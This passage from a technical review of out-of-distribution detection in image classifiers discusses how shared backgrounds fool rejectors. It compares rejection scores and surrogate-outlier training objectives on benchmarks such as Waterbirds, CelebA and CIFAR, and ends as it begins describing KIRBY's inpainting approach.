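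Ming and colleagues also checked which class the classifier assigned to the outliers. On average, the Waterbirds classifier labeled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird". It had only two classes, so it labeled the other 19.3% of the land scenes "waterbird", a share about 75 points lower than for the water scenes. A classifier that ignored scenery would have given similar shares for both. This is much stronger evidence than the FPR95 trend, and it does not depend on a threshold.

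However, in a two-class task, even a slight preference decides the label, so the direction of an error does not show how confident the classifier was. The scenes also contain no prominent object whose features could compete with the background.

The same problem can arise from cues other than scenery. Ming and colleagues trained a gray-hair classifier on a CelebA sample in which most gray-haired people were men. It labeled 86.5% of bald men "gray hair". FPR95 was 71.3% for bald men and between 5.6% and 18.9% for the conventional outliers. But the conventional outliers contain no faces, so bald men resemble the training images in many ways besides gender. Bald men also tend to be older and may have some gray hair left. Reducing the correlation between gender and gray hair from about 0.8 to 0.7 lowered FPR95 by only one point, so we can learn little from this experiment about how much the correlation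 itself matters.

### Moving objects to other backgrounds

Wang and colleagues changed the images themselves. They used COCO, a photograph collection with pixel-level outlines of objects, and chose 12 known classes and 6 unknown ones. They then trained a classifier on each of four versions of the known-class images:

- ordinary photographs
- cut-out objects on plain gray
- objects pasted onto another whole photograph, which may contain its own object
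- objects pasted onto the background of another photograph

They tested each classifier in four settings and used confidence as the rejection score. Each cell below gives accuracy on the known classes, then AUROC for separating known from unknown classes, both in percent:

| Test images | Trained on ordinary photographs | Trained on cut-outs on gray | Trained on objects on whole photographs | Trained on objects on other backgrounds |
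|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 80.1 / 67.2 | 17.9 / 52.7 | 73.6 / 68.3 | 76.4 / 69.5 |
| Known objects on new backgrounds, ordinary unknowns | 69.3 / 59.0 | 30.2 / 53.0 | 85.8 / 83.3 | 87.3 / 83.6 |
| Cut-outs on gray | 72.5 / 64.7 | 92.4 / 82.0 | 89.3 / 75.4 | 91.5 / 81.0 |
| Ordinary photographs, unknowns from iNaturalist | 80.1 / 74.9 | 17.9 / 50.9 | 73.6 / 85.4 | 76.4 / 85.6 |

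In the first column of results, new backgrounds cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 80.1% to 69.3%, although the objects stayed the same. AUROC fell from 67.2% to 59.0% because the classifier became less sure about known objects, which made its responses to them harder to tell apart from its responses to unknown ones.

Training a classifier on cut-outs, which have no background, does not teach it to ignore backgrounds. The resulting classifier was 92.4% accurate on cut-outs but only 17.9% accurate on ordinary photographs. When water or grass appears at test time, the network produces features that training never constrained, and global average pooling mixes them into the logits. To learn that a background is irrelevant, a classifier needs to be trained on many backgrounds that do not predict the class.

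The training images for the two classifiers trained on pasted objects did include such backgrounds. Using whole photographs as backgrounds reduced accuracy on ordinary images more, probably because a second object in the picture sometimes contradicts the label.

The test that gave them an AUROC of more than 83% on known objects with new backgrounds favors them, because all its known images are composites, like their training images, and all its unknown images are ordinary photographs. A classifier could score well partly by being more confident about pasted objects. In the fairer tests, which use no composites, training on other backgrounds raised AUROC by only 2.3 points for unknown COCO classes, from 67.2% to 69.5%, and by 10.7 points for unknowns from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Removing the link between object and background helped least where known and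 unknown images came from the same collection and probably had the most scenery in common.

### Separating the background from the editing

Cutting and pasting also leaves rough edges and mismatched lighting. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) controlled for this in an earlier experiment, reported in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped ImageNet images into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and pasted each object onto two kinds of background, one from another image of the same class and one from an image of a random class. Both composites contain editing errors, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of a background that doesn't match the class.

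Their results for ResNet-50, another convolutional network, show why the control matters:

| Test images | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on a same-class background | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a random-class background | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The network trained on all of ImageNet was about 20 points less accurate on images with random backgrounds than on the originals, but only 6 of those points came from the class of the background. For the network trained on nine classes, the background's class accounted for 14 of the 21 points lost. Wang and colleagues measured a drop of 11 points without a same-class control, so their figure may also include some damage from editing.

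Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on backgrounds alone. These networks reached about 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this success may come from the object's size, which remains visible in the shape of the erased area. A network trained only on cut-out objects still scored about 23% on the background-only images.

The paper's most widely quoted result is that backgrounds can fool a classifier on 87.5% of objects. This is a worst-case figure, because it counts an object if a search found at least one background that made the classifier answer with the background's class. Any single background fooled the classifier on fewer objects, though the most misleading insect background made it label 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

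Training on random backgrounds reduced the dependence on background. It raised accuracy on random-background images by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy somewhat on the originals. Xiao and colleagues also found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to lose less accuracy when the background was mismatched, even though they were better at classifying backgrounds alone.

### What newer classifiers do

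Later classifiers still depend on backgrounds, but the size of the effect varies greatly by class. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of COCO object onto eight kinds of background and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the same object on plain gray. They are averages over 20 of the classifiers:

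| Object | Sky | Grass | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −5.5 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −23.9 | −23.7 | −13.5 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

Buildings lowered accuracy on airplanes by 51 percentage points, while sky lowered it by only 5.5. Accuracy on dogs barely changed, which may be partly due to the scoring. Li adds up the probabilities of all ImageNet classes that belong to a label, and ImageNet has more than 100 dog classes, so many small probabilities can add up to a high score for "dog".

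Li then used these 20 classifiers to find the most harmful way of assigning one background to each object, and tested it on the other 20 with new photographs. To control for the effects of editing, Li pasted each object back onto its own background and excluded classifiers whose accuracy changed by more than one percentage point. For the 14 that remained, accuracy was 50.3% on random assignments and 43.7% on the harmful one, so the same backgrounds also mislead classifiers that weren't used to choose them. Two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, accounted for most of the drop.

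In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including vision transformers and models trained on images with text. They placed objects on backgrounds taken from increasingly unrelated ImageNet classes. Top-1 accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related ones. The pattern held on average for every model, although a minority of backgrounds, more often human-made settings, had the opposite effect.

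In another part of the study, closer to outlier detection, Bersch and colleagues erased the object from ImageNet photographs and filled the hole by inpainting, producing shared-background outliers. Six representative models still predicted the missing object's class in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong predictions were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing one. Xiao and colleagues warned that inpainting can in principle reintroduce the object, but people supervised the process here. The study measured the models' predicted classes but not their confidence, so it does not show what share of these images a rejector would accept.

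Experiments on recognition establish that backgrounds affect the logits. A direct test of rejection would compare the same unknown object's scores on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds. Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, came close to this with colored digits. They trained a classifier on red and green zeros and ones, then used other digits in red and green as one set of outliers and blue digits as another. The two sets differ mainly in whether the color is familiar. Across this dataset, Waterbirds and CelebA, outliers with a familiar cue were generally harder to detect. Detection by confidence also got worse as the correlation between cue and label grew, sometimes falling to chance or below. This supports the trend Ming and colleagues found, although Zhang and Ranganath warn that results on Waterbirds depend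 on the random seed used to generate the dataset.

### Whether a different score helps

Changing the rejection score is the cheapest possible remedy because it leaves the classifier as it is. Ming and colleagues compared five scores. Besides confidence and energy, they tested ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before measuring confidence, and two scores based on the network's internal features. The Gram score compares correlations between features with those found in training. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from an image's features $r(x)$ to the nearest class average:

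$$M(x) = \min_k \sqrt{(r(x)-\mu_k)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (r(x)-\mu_k)}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average feature list of class $k$, and $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within the classes. A large distance indicates an outlier. FPR95 in percent, for shared-background outliers (or bald men, for CelebA) and then conventional outliers, was:

| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
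| Confidence | 74.7 / 47.5 | 83.7 / 22.6 | 43.0 / 3.2 |
| ODIN | 77.3 / 34.1 | 81.1 / 11.5 | 38.1 / 1.9 |
| Energy | 74.2 / 37.4 | 71.3 / 13.9 | 30.5 / 7.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4 / 0.8 | 78.8 / 2.3 | 15.0 / 0.0 |
| Gram | 58.3 / 0.7 | 81.2 / 3.1 | 4.3 / 0.1 |

On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis score almost eliminated errors on conventional outliers but still accepted 69.4% of the shared-background ones. A benchmark with only conventional outliers would have made the problem look solved. The Gram score did better on shared backgrounds in two datasets, but on CelebA it was worse than the energy score.

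An invented example shows how distance can fail. Suppose a network has three features: how waterbird-like the object is, how watery the scene is, and how unusual the scene is. Each has a spread of 1 within a class. The average waterbird is at $(2, 2, 0)$ and the average landbird at $(-2, -2, 0)$. About 95% of waterbirds lie within 2.8 of their average. A boat on a lake at $(0, 2, 0)$ is only 2 away, so the rejector accepts it. A cat in a kitchen at $(0, 0, 6)$ is about 6.6 from both averages, so the rejector catches it. The boat's scenery matches the average waterbird's, so only the object feature adds to its distance.

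Zhang and Ranganath also object that Ming and colleagues combined features from all layers of the network, which requires some outliers for tuning. When Zhang and Ranganath used only the last layer before the classification step, the Mahalanobis score depended less on the correlation than confidence did, but it performed poorly, sometimes worse than the logit-based scores.

### Training that breaks the link

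Ming and colleagues also tried five training methods intended to produce invariant classifiers, which work in every environment. On Waterbirds at a correlation of 0.7, ordinary training gave an FPR95 of 74.2% on shared-background outliers, and the five methods gave 70.8% to 73.8%. These differences were far smaller than the standard deviations of 11 to 16 points. On CelebA, the best method improved FPR95 by 2.5 points. These results fit their theorem that an invariant classifier can still rely on the background.

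Zhang and Ranganath give another explanation, based on the design of the test. One environment contained only water backgrounds and the other only land backgrounds, so predicting well in one did little to constrain predictions in the other. Methods such as invariant risk minimization need environments in which the background predicts the class to different degrees. Methods that hide the environment from the features may also discard useful information about the bird, because that information correlates with the background. The failure is therefore not strong evidence against debiased training in general.

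Their own remedy gives more weight to training images that break the pattern. It comes from *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), where the aim was to improve classification. An image with class $y$ and background $z$ receives the weight

$$w(y,z) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}$$

Suppose 1,000 training images contain equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, with a correlation of 0.9. The 450 waterbirds on water each get a weight of $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56, and the 50 waterbirds on land each get a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. Each group then counts as 250 images, and the same holds for landbirds. Water no longer predicts the class, so the gradient that put weight on the background in the earlier ship calculation disappears.

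On Waterbirds at a correlation of 0.7, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC for shared-background outliers from 82.1% to 86.9%. Zhang and Ranganath report the gain as statistically significant, though it is only about twice the standard error calculated from their published figures. The method normally requires a background label for every training image, but using the image's outer border instead worked about as well on Waterbirds.

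The gain from reweighting is probably limited. Reweighting imitates a dataset with a correlation of 0.5, which makes the background useless for choosing a class but does not make it look unfamiliar. Ming and colleagues' classifiers trained on such a dataset had a similar AUROC of 88.5%, and they still accepted 59.9% of the shared-background outliers.

Reweighting also needs some images that break the pattern, since a group with no images cannot receive more weight. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) removed all waterbirds on land and all landbirds on water from the training set, then measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handled worst. The accuracy of one related method, which retrains the last layer on balanced data, fell from 90.7% to 15.1%. Their own method, which creates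 the missing combinations by pasting cut-out birds onto inpainted backgrounds, reached about 92%. They tested only classification, so whether their method also improves rejection is unknown.

### Prototypes and pretrained features

A different approach leaves the network unchanged and looks for hidden groups within each class. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces SPROD, which needs neither outliers nor background labels. It works in three steps:

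1. SPROD scales each training image's features to length 1 and averages them by class. Each average is a prototype.
2. It assigns every training image to the nearest prototype. A waterbird that lands closer to the landbird prototype probably stands on land, so SPROD gives such misclassified images a separate prototype within their true class.
3. It reassigns the images of each class to the nearest of that class's prototypes and recalculates the averages.

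A new image's rejection score is its distance to the nearest prototype. If waterbirds had a single prototype, the many images on water would pull the average toward water scenes. Separate prototypes reduce this pull.

The paper compares SPROD with 11 other scores on five sets of outliers that share a misleading cue with the training images. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, these are UrbanCars (city and country cars with matching scenery and objects), Animals MetaCoCo (photographs of animals in eight kinds of setting) and Spurious ImageNet. FPR95 in percent was:

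| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 87.9 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 83.8 | 74.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 49.2 | 96.0 | 39.0 | 93.0 | 90.5 |
| Nearest neighbor | 4.8 | 94.4 | 42.5 | 79.9 | 70.4 |
| SPROD | 4.7 | 93.7 | 19.0 | 70.1 | 58.0 |

SPROD's 4.7% on Waterbirds is far below anything Ming and colleagues achieved, but its prototypes account for little of the improvement. A plain nearest-neighbor score, which measures the distance to similar training images, did almost as well at 4.8%. Both used features from a pretrained ResNet-50 that had not been trained on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for scores based on features. Apparently, a network trained on a much broader set of images can tell a bird from an empty landscape, but loses some of that ability when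 it learns to separate two classes partly by their scenery.

Waterbirds is a fairly easy test for pretrained features because its outliers are scenes without birds. CelebA is much harder. SPROD accepted 93.7% of the bald men used as outliers, perhaps because general image features capture little about hair. The dataset also contains labeling errors. SPROD's lead over the nearest-neighbor score was largest on UrbanCars, where SPROD had an FPR95 of 19.0% and the nearest-neighbor score had 42.5%.

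Spurious ImageNet is closer to practical use. Its outliers are real photographs that contain a misleading cue but not the object, such as a bird feeder without a bird. ImageNet classifiers consistently assign these photographs to particular classes. With 100 known classes, SPROD accepted 58.0% of them. The best scoring method in the comparison, which measures similarity to stored feature patterns for each class, accepted 52.6%.

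## What a rejector learns from surrogate outliers

Classifiers still accepted many shared-background outliers with either a different score or reweighted training images. Surrogate outliers are a more direct remedy because they give the network examples of what to reject. The network learns whatever separates those examples from the ID images. If the surrogates have unfamiliar backgrounds, the background alone may be enough to tell them apart, and the rejector can do well in training without learning anything about objects.

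### Four training objectives

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, keeps the classifier's $K$ outputs and adds a term to the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{OE}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{sur}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}$ is an average over the ID training images and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{sur}}$ is an average over the surrogates. The second term is smallest when every class has probability $1/K$, so minimizing it lowers the classifier's confidence on surrogates. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight $\gamma$ to 0.5 for images.

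For each surrogate, a training step lowers the logit of class $k$ in proportion to $p(k \mid x) - 1/K$. In the earlier ship example, the classifier gave an unfamiliar object on water a "ship" probability of 91%. Training on that picture as a surrogate would lower the weight between water and "ship" in proportion to the amount of water times $0.91 - 0.10 = 0.81$. A surrogate without water would not change that weight.

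A binary rejector has a single output $q(x)$, the estimated probability that an image is ID:

$$L_{\text{bin}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log q(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{sur}}\big[-\log(1-q(x))\big]$$

A rejector can be a separate network, which leaves the classifier and its confident mistakes unchanged. It can also be an extra output on the classifier, in which case classification and rejection share all the earlier layers.

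A third option is to add a reject class, numbered $K+1$, to the $K$ known classes. Every surrogate outlier gets that label, and training uses ordinary cross-entropy. The rejection score is the probability of the reject class. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues, 2021) points out that this loss has no weighting hyperparameter to tune. The probabilities of the known classes also no longer have to sum to 1, so a classifier with ten known classes can give each of them a probability below 0.1.

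Liu and colleagues instead fine-tune the classifier so that ID images have low energy and surrogates have high energy:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{sur}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]\Big)$$

With margins of $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$, an ID image with an energy of $-20$ adds a penalty of $3^2 = 9$, and a surrogate with an energy of $-10$ adds $5^2 = 25$. (Liu and colleagues tried both values, although their paper appears to swap the labels on the two lists of margins.) This loss controls the overall level of the logits, which ordinary cross-entropy leaves free. It limits energy on one side only, so an ID image's energy can fall far below its margin without penalty. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution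 Detection for Graphs* (2025) identifies such extreme values as a problem in networks of linked data points, where detectors pass scores between neighbors.

### What the objectives cost in accuracy

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared all four objectives. Their surrogates came from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, which they shrank to CIFAR's size. Accuracy on known classes and average FPR95 on unseen outlier sets, in percent, were:

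| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogates (confidence) | 95.2 | 53.0 | 77.2 | 67.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 95.1 | 15.2 | 77.2 | 35.0 |
| Binary output on the classifier | 95.3 | 19.6 | 77.4 | 31.9 |
| Reject class | 95.2 | 18.8 | 77.6 | 31.1 |
| Energy margin | 94.1 | 18.6 | 73.5 | 35.9 |

Only the energy margin noticeably reduced accuracy, possibly because it was the only objective applied by fine-tuning an already trained classifier. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, energy fine-tuning lowered the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 5.16% to 4.87% and raised it on CIFAR-100 from 24.0% to 24.6%.

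Surrogates can even improve accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had an error rate of 5.16% with ordinary training, 5.27% after fine-tuning with outlier exposure, and 4.26% when they used outlier exposure from the start. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that the extra images help the network learn better features. The more reliable drawback is extra computation, because each of their training steps used 256 surrogates alongside 128 ID images.

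Researchers have disagreed about whether a reject class works better than outlier exposure. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it performed worse. Thulasidasan and colleagues found the opposite. With Places365 scenes as outliers, their CIFAR-10 classifier wrongly flagged 0.2% of ID images when it caught 95% of the outliers, compared with 17.3% for outlier exposure. However, they took the 17.3% figure from Hendrycks and colleagues' fine-tuned network and apparently trained their own network with surrogates from the start, which by itself improves detection.

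In Bitterwolf and colleagues' more closely matched comparison, the differences almost disappear. Averaged over five combinations of ID images and surrogates, FPR95 was 19.5% for outlier exposure, 19.3% for the reject class and 18.9% for the binary output, compared with 60.8% without surrogates. So the choice among these three losses seems to matter little when the surrogates are large collections of photographs.

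### The case for a reject class

The choice can matter more when the surrogates lie in a narrow band around the ID images. Some researchers generate such surrogates hoping that low confidence in the band will extend to everything beyond it. Vernekar and colleagues argue that it generally won't, because of the far-field effect described earlier. Uniform training can make the logits equal at a surrogate while their slopes still differ, so confidence can approach 100% farther out.

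If the reject class has the steepest logit, the network becomes increasingly certain about rejecting as the distance grows. Training can achieve this much more easily than an exact tie between known classes, which would keep confidence low at every distance. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they cannot guarantee the reject logit will be the steepest.

They tested the argument on two clusters of points in a plane, with surrogates close around each cluster. The classifier trained for uniform predictions was highly confident about many distant points, while the one with a reject class rejected them. When the surrogates covered the whole test area, both classifiers worked and neither was clearly better. This fits the small differences that Bitterwolf and colleagues found with varied photographs.

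The advantage also depends on the surrogates surrounding the classes completely. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) trained a generative network to produce the surrogates, but it left gaps even in two dimensions. They therefore combined two kinds of generated outliers for handwritten digits, one that mostly alters background pixels and one that mostly alters the digit itself. A reject class trained on both had an FPR95 of 1.6% on handwritten letters, compared with 31.0% for the earlier uniform-prediction method, and accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 98.9%. Because the two methods used different surrogates, the result does not show how much of the gain came from the reject class.

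### What a binary rejector estimates

Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{sur}}(x)$ be the densities of ID images and surrogates, which measure how common images like $x$ are in each group. Let $\pi$ be the share of ID images in training. An image $x$ then contributes

$$-\pi\, p_{\text{in}}(x)\log q(x) - (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{sur}}(x)\log(1-q(x))$$

to the expected binary loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $q(x)$ to zero gives the best possible output:

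$$q^*(x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}{\pi\, p_{\text{in}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{sur}}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{r(x) + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{sur}}(x)}$$

With equal shares, a ratio of 9 gives an output of 0.9 and a ratio of 1 gives 0.5. The output always rises with the ratio, so ranking images by either one gives the same order. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores that give the same order have the same AUROC and FPR95 on any outliers. The share $\pi$ changes the output values but not the order.

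The ratio compares ID images with the surrogates, not with outliers in general. If $x$ has zero density under both distributions, the ratio is $0/0$ and the loss places no constraint on $q(x)$. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend surrogates whose distribution covers every possible image. Uniform noise formally covers them all, but almost none of it looks like a photograph. Their binary rejector, trained to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise, recognized noise perfectly but averaged an AUROC of 45.9% on seven other outlier sets, slightly worse than chance.

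The same analysis explains some failures of generative models. For uniform noise, $p_{\text{sur}}$ is constant, so ranking images by likelihood alone is equivalent to using an ideal binary rejector trained against noise. The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues is equivalent to an ideal binary rejector trained against their randomly damaged images. When Bitterwolf and colleagues ran Ren's code for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they obtained an AUROC of 12.6% instead of the published 93.1%, which casts doubt on the published result.

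### How the other objectives use the ratio

For a reject class, the best possible value of $1 - p(K+1 \mid x)$ is simply $q^*(x)$. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the energy margin leads to the same order of images, because the best possible negative energy is

$$-E^*(x) = q^*(x)\,(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{out}}$$

With the margins used above, it rises in a straight line from 5 for a certain outlier to 23 for a certain ID image.

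Outlier exposure combines the ratio with the classifier's certainty about the class:

$$\max_y\, p^*(y \mid x) = q^*(x)\Big(\max_y\, p(y \mid x, \text{in}) - \frac{1}{K}\Big) + \frac{1}{K}$$

Here $p(y \mid x, \text{in})$ is the probability of class $y$ given that the image is ID. With ten classes, an image with $q^* = 0.5$ and an obvious class scores 0.55. An image with $q^* = 0.9$ whose most likely class has probability 0.4 scores 0.37, so outlier exposure would reject the second image even though it is more likely to be ID.

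Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that identifies the country of a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the classifier rightly gives every country the same probability when a photograph shows that side. Outlier exposure with poker chips as surrogates trains it to do the same for the chips, so it cannot tell them from coins showing the common side. Adding a reject class lets the classifier separate the two.

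Class certainty is useful, however, when the surrogates differ from the outliers at test time. On CIFAR-100 images, the CIFAR-10 classifier with a reject class had an FPR95 of 72.0% when the score was the reject probability alone. FPR95 was 55.2% when the score was the largest probability among the ten known classes, which ideally equals $q^*(x)$ times the class certainty.

These formulas describe ideal outputs. Real networks only approximate them, and the approximation is poorest for images unlike anything in training.

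### Splitting the ratio into background and object

Suppose that an image consists of a background $b$ and an object part $o$, which may be empty. The ratio then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(b,o)}{p_{\text{sur}}(b,o)} = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(b)}{p_{\text{sur}}(b)} \times \frac{p_{\text{in}}(o \mid b)}{p_{\text{sur}}(o \mid b)}$$

The first factor compares how common the background is in the two groups. The second compares how common the object part is among images with that background.

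If the surrogates have the same backgrounds as the ID images, in the same proportions, the first factor is 1 for every image. The background then gives the rejector no information about the group, so only the object part can separate ID images from surrogates.

If the backgrounds differ, the rejector can rely partly on them to separate ID images from surrogates. Suppose grass appears in 90% of ID images and 10% of surrogates. The first factor is then 9 for grass and 1/9 for anything else, so a rejector that looked only at the background would be right 90% of the time. If the two groups had no backgrounds in common, it would always be right in training and would have no errors from which to learn about the object.

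For the first factor to be 1, the surrogates only have to match the backgrounds of all classes taken together. A separate binary rejector trained on them would ignore water, but the classifier behind it could still associate water with ships. Outlier exposure acts directly on that association if some surrogates contain water.

### A two-feature example

Suppose images have two yes-or-no features, object and grass. All ID images contain the object, and 90% of them show it on grass. Images in surrogate set A contain neither the object nor grass. Images in surrogate set B never contain the object, but 90% of them show grass.

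| Image | Share of ID | Share of A | Ratio with A | Share of B | Ratio with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object on grass | 0.9 | 0 | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| Object elsewhere | 0.1 | 0 | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| Grass, no object | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.9 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

An empty lawn is a shared-background outlier. With set B its ratio is 0, so the ideal rejector rejects it. With set A its ratio is undefined. The rules "accept if the object is present" and "accept if the object or grass is present" both make no errors on set A, but the first rejects the lawn and the second accepts it. Whether a network rejects the lawn depends on which rule its design and training lead it to learn.

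The first training step suggests which way a simple network leans. Take a binary rejector that adds up a weight for the object and a weight for grass, with both starting at 0, so that $q(x) = 0.5$ for every image. Each weight changes by 0.5 times the feature's average in the ID images, minus 0.5 times its average in the surrogates. For the object, this is $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0 = 0.50$ with either set. For grass, it is $0.5 \times 0.9 - 0 = 0.45$ with set A and $0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0$ with set B. The scores after one step are:

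| Image | Trained on A | Trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| Object on grass | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Object elsewhere | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Grass, no object | 0.45 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With set A, the lawn scores almost as high as a real object away from grass. If the network's object feature responded to only 80% of real objects, its weight would be 0.40 and the lawn would score higher than the object. This could realistically happen, because grass is probably easier to detect than most objects.

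Very long training would correct this linear model, because a tenth of the ID images show the object without grass and the model has to accept them too. If all ID images showed grass, the two features would be identical throughout training on set A, so their weights would stay equal.

In theory, a few lawns in set A would be enough to teach the rejector to reject lawns, since the lawn's ratio would then be 0. In practice, it could learn this slowly. If 1% of set A were lawns, the first step would still give grass a weight of 0.445. Later steps would concentrate more on those lawns because the rejector gets them wrong. A large, varied collection may therefore contain the right surrogates but too few of them to have much influence. Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult surrogates more weight, which improved detection of the hardest outliers but made detection of noise slightly worse.

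### Where the example is too simple

Real images do not divide neatly into object and background. A ship adds a wake and a reflection to the water, and photographers frame a picture of a ship differently from a picture of the sea. The background factor would be exactly 1 only if the surrogates matched the ID images in all such respects, not just in the amount of water. Network features also mix object and background.

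Set B also contains only empty backgrounds, not backgrounds with a different object. An image of a cow on the lawn is in neither the ID images nor set B, so its ratio is again undefined. The rejector will reject the image if it has learned to look for the known object, but may accept it if it has only learned to reject empty lawns.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, express this limit as a bound. In slightly simplified form, it holds with high probability under some technical assumptions:

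$$R_{\text{real}} \leq \min_w\big(R_{\text{in}}(w) + \gamma R_{\text{sur}}(w)\big) + \gamma\, L\, W(p_{\text{out}}, p_{\text{sur}}) + \text{sampling error}$$

The left side is the trained network's expected loss on ID images plus $\gamma$ times its expected loss on real outliers. The minimum is the lowest loss that any network weights $w$ could achieve on ID images and surrogates. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn the surrogates into the real outliers, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change between similar images. The guarantee weakens as $W$ grows. A cow on a lawn is usually closer in pixels to an empty lawn than to a bedroom, which is an argument for keeping the background. But $L$ can be very large for a deep network, and a weak guarantee does not mean that detection will fail.

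In experiments, surrogate outliers have both improved and worsened the rejection of other kinds of outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as surrogates, and it became much better at detecting emojis and other icons. Bitterwolf and colleagues used house numbers as surrogate outliers for CIFAR-10. Their binary output rejected every house number but accepted 85% of OpenImages photographs and 96% of classroom scenes, compared with 66% and 53% for an ordinary classifier's confidence score.

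Traces of how researchers prepared the images can also separate the two groups. Such a trace adds another factor to the ratio, one that can decide the result regardless of the object. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that shrinking the surrogates and the ID images with different methods is enough to give a binary rejector perfect training accuracy that does not carry over to new outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as surrogates, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

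A subtler difference in origin may explain why OpenImages surrogates worked poorly on near outliers. The binary output trained on them accepted only 0.04% of new OpenImages pictures but 77.5% of CIFAR-100 images, more than the 60.4% accepted by an ordinary classifier's confidence score. With surrogates from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of the CIFAR images, it accepted 24.7% of CIFAR-100 images. The shared source removes differences in preparation, but it probably also makes the surrogates more like CIFAR-100, so either effect could explain the lower rate. 80 Million Tiny Images has since been withdrawn because it contains offensive pictures.

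The same risk applies to any set B made by editing photographs, as in KIRBY, where Kim and colleagues erase the object and fill the hole. If the filling leaves a recognizable smooth patch, the rejector can learn to look for the patch. An unedited photograph of an empty lawn has neither the object nor the patch, so it resembles neither training group and its ratio is again undefined.

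## Building outliers by erasing the object and inpainting the hole

KIRBY (Key In-distribution feature Replacement BY inpainting) turns each training photograph into a surrogate outlier by removing the object and keeping the scenery. For example, a picture of a ship becomes a picture of water. A rejector then learns to tell the original pictures from the altered ones. The method, by Kim and colleagues, needs no outside images and leaves the classifier unchanged.

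Each surrogate is made from a training image, so the background should barely help a binary rejector tell the two apart. This depends on KIRBY removing the objects and hiding the holes well.

### Class activation maps

KIRBY finds the object with a class activation map (CAM), so nobody has to outline it by hand. The original type of map, from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, plots how much each position in the last feature grid contributes to a class's logit:

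$$M_j = \sum_c w_{kc}\, z_{jc}$$

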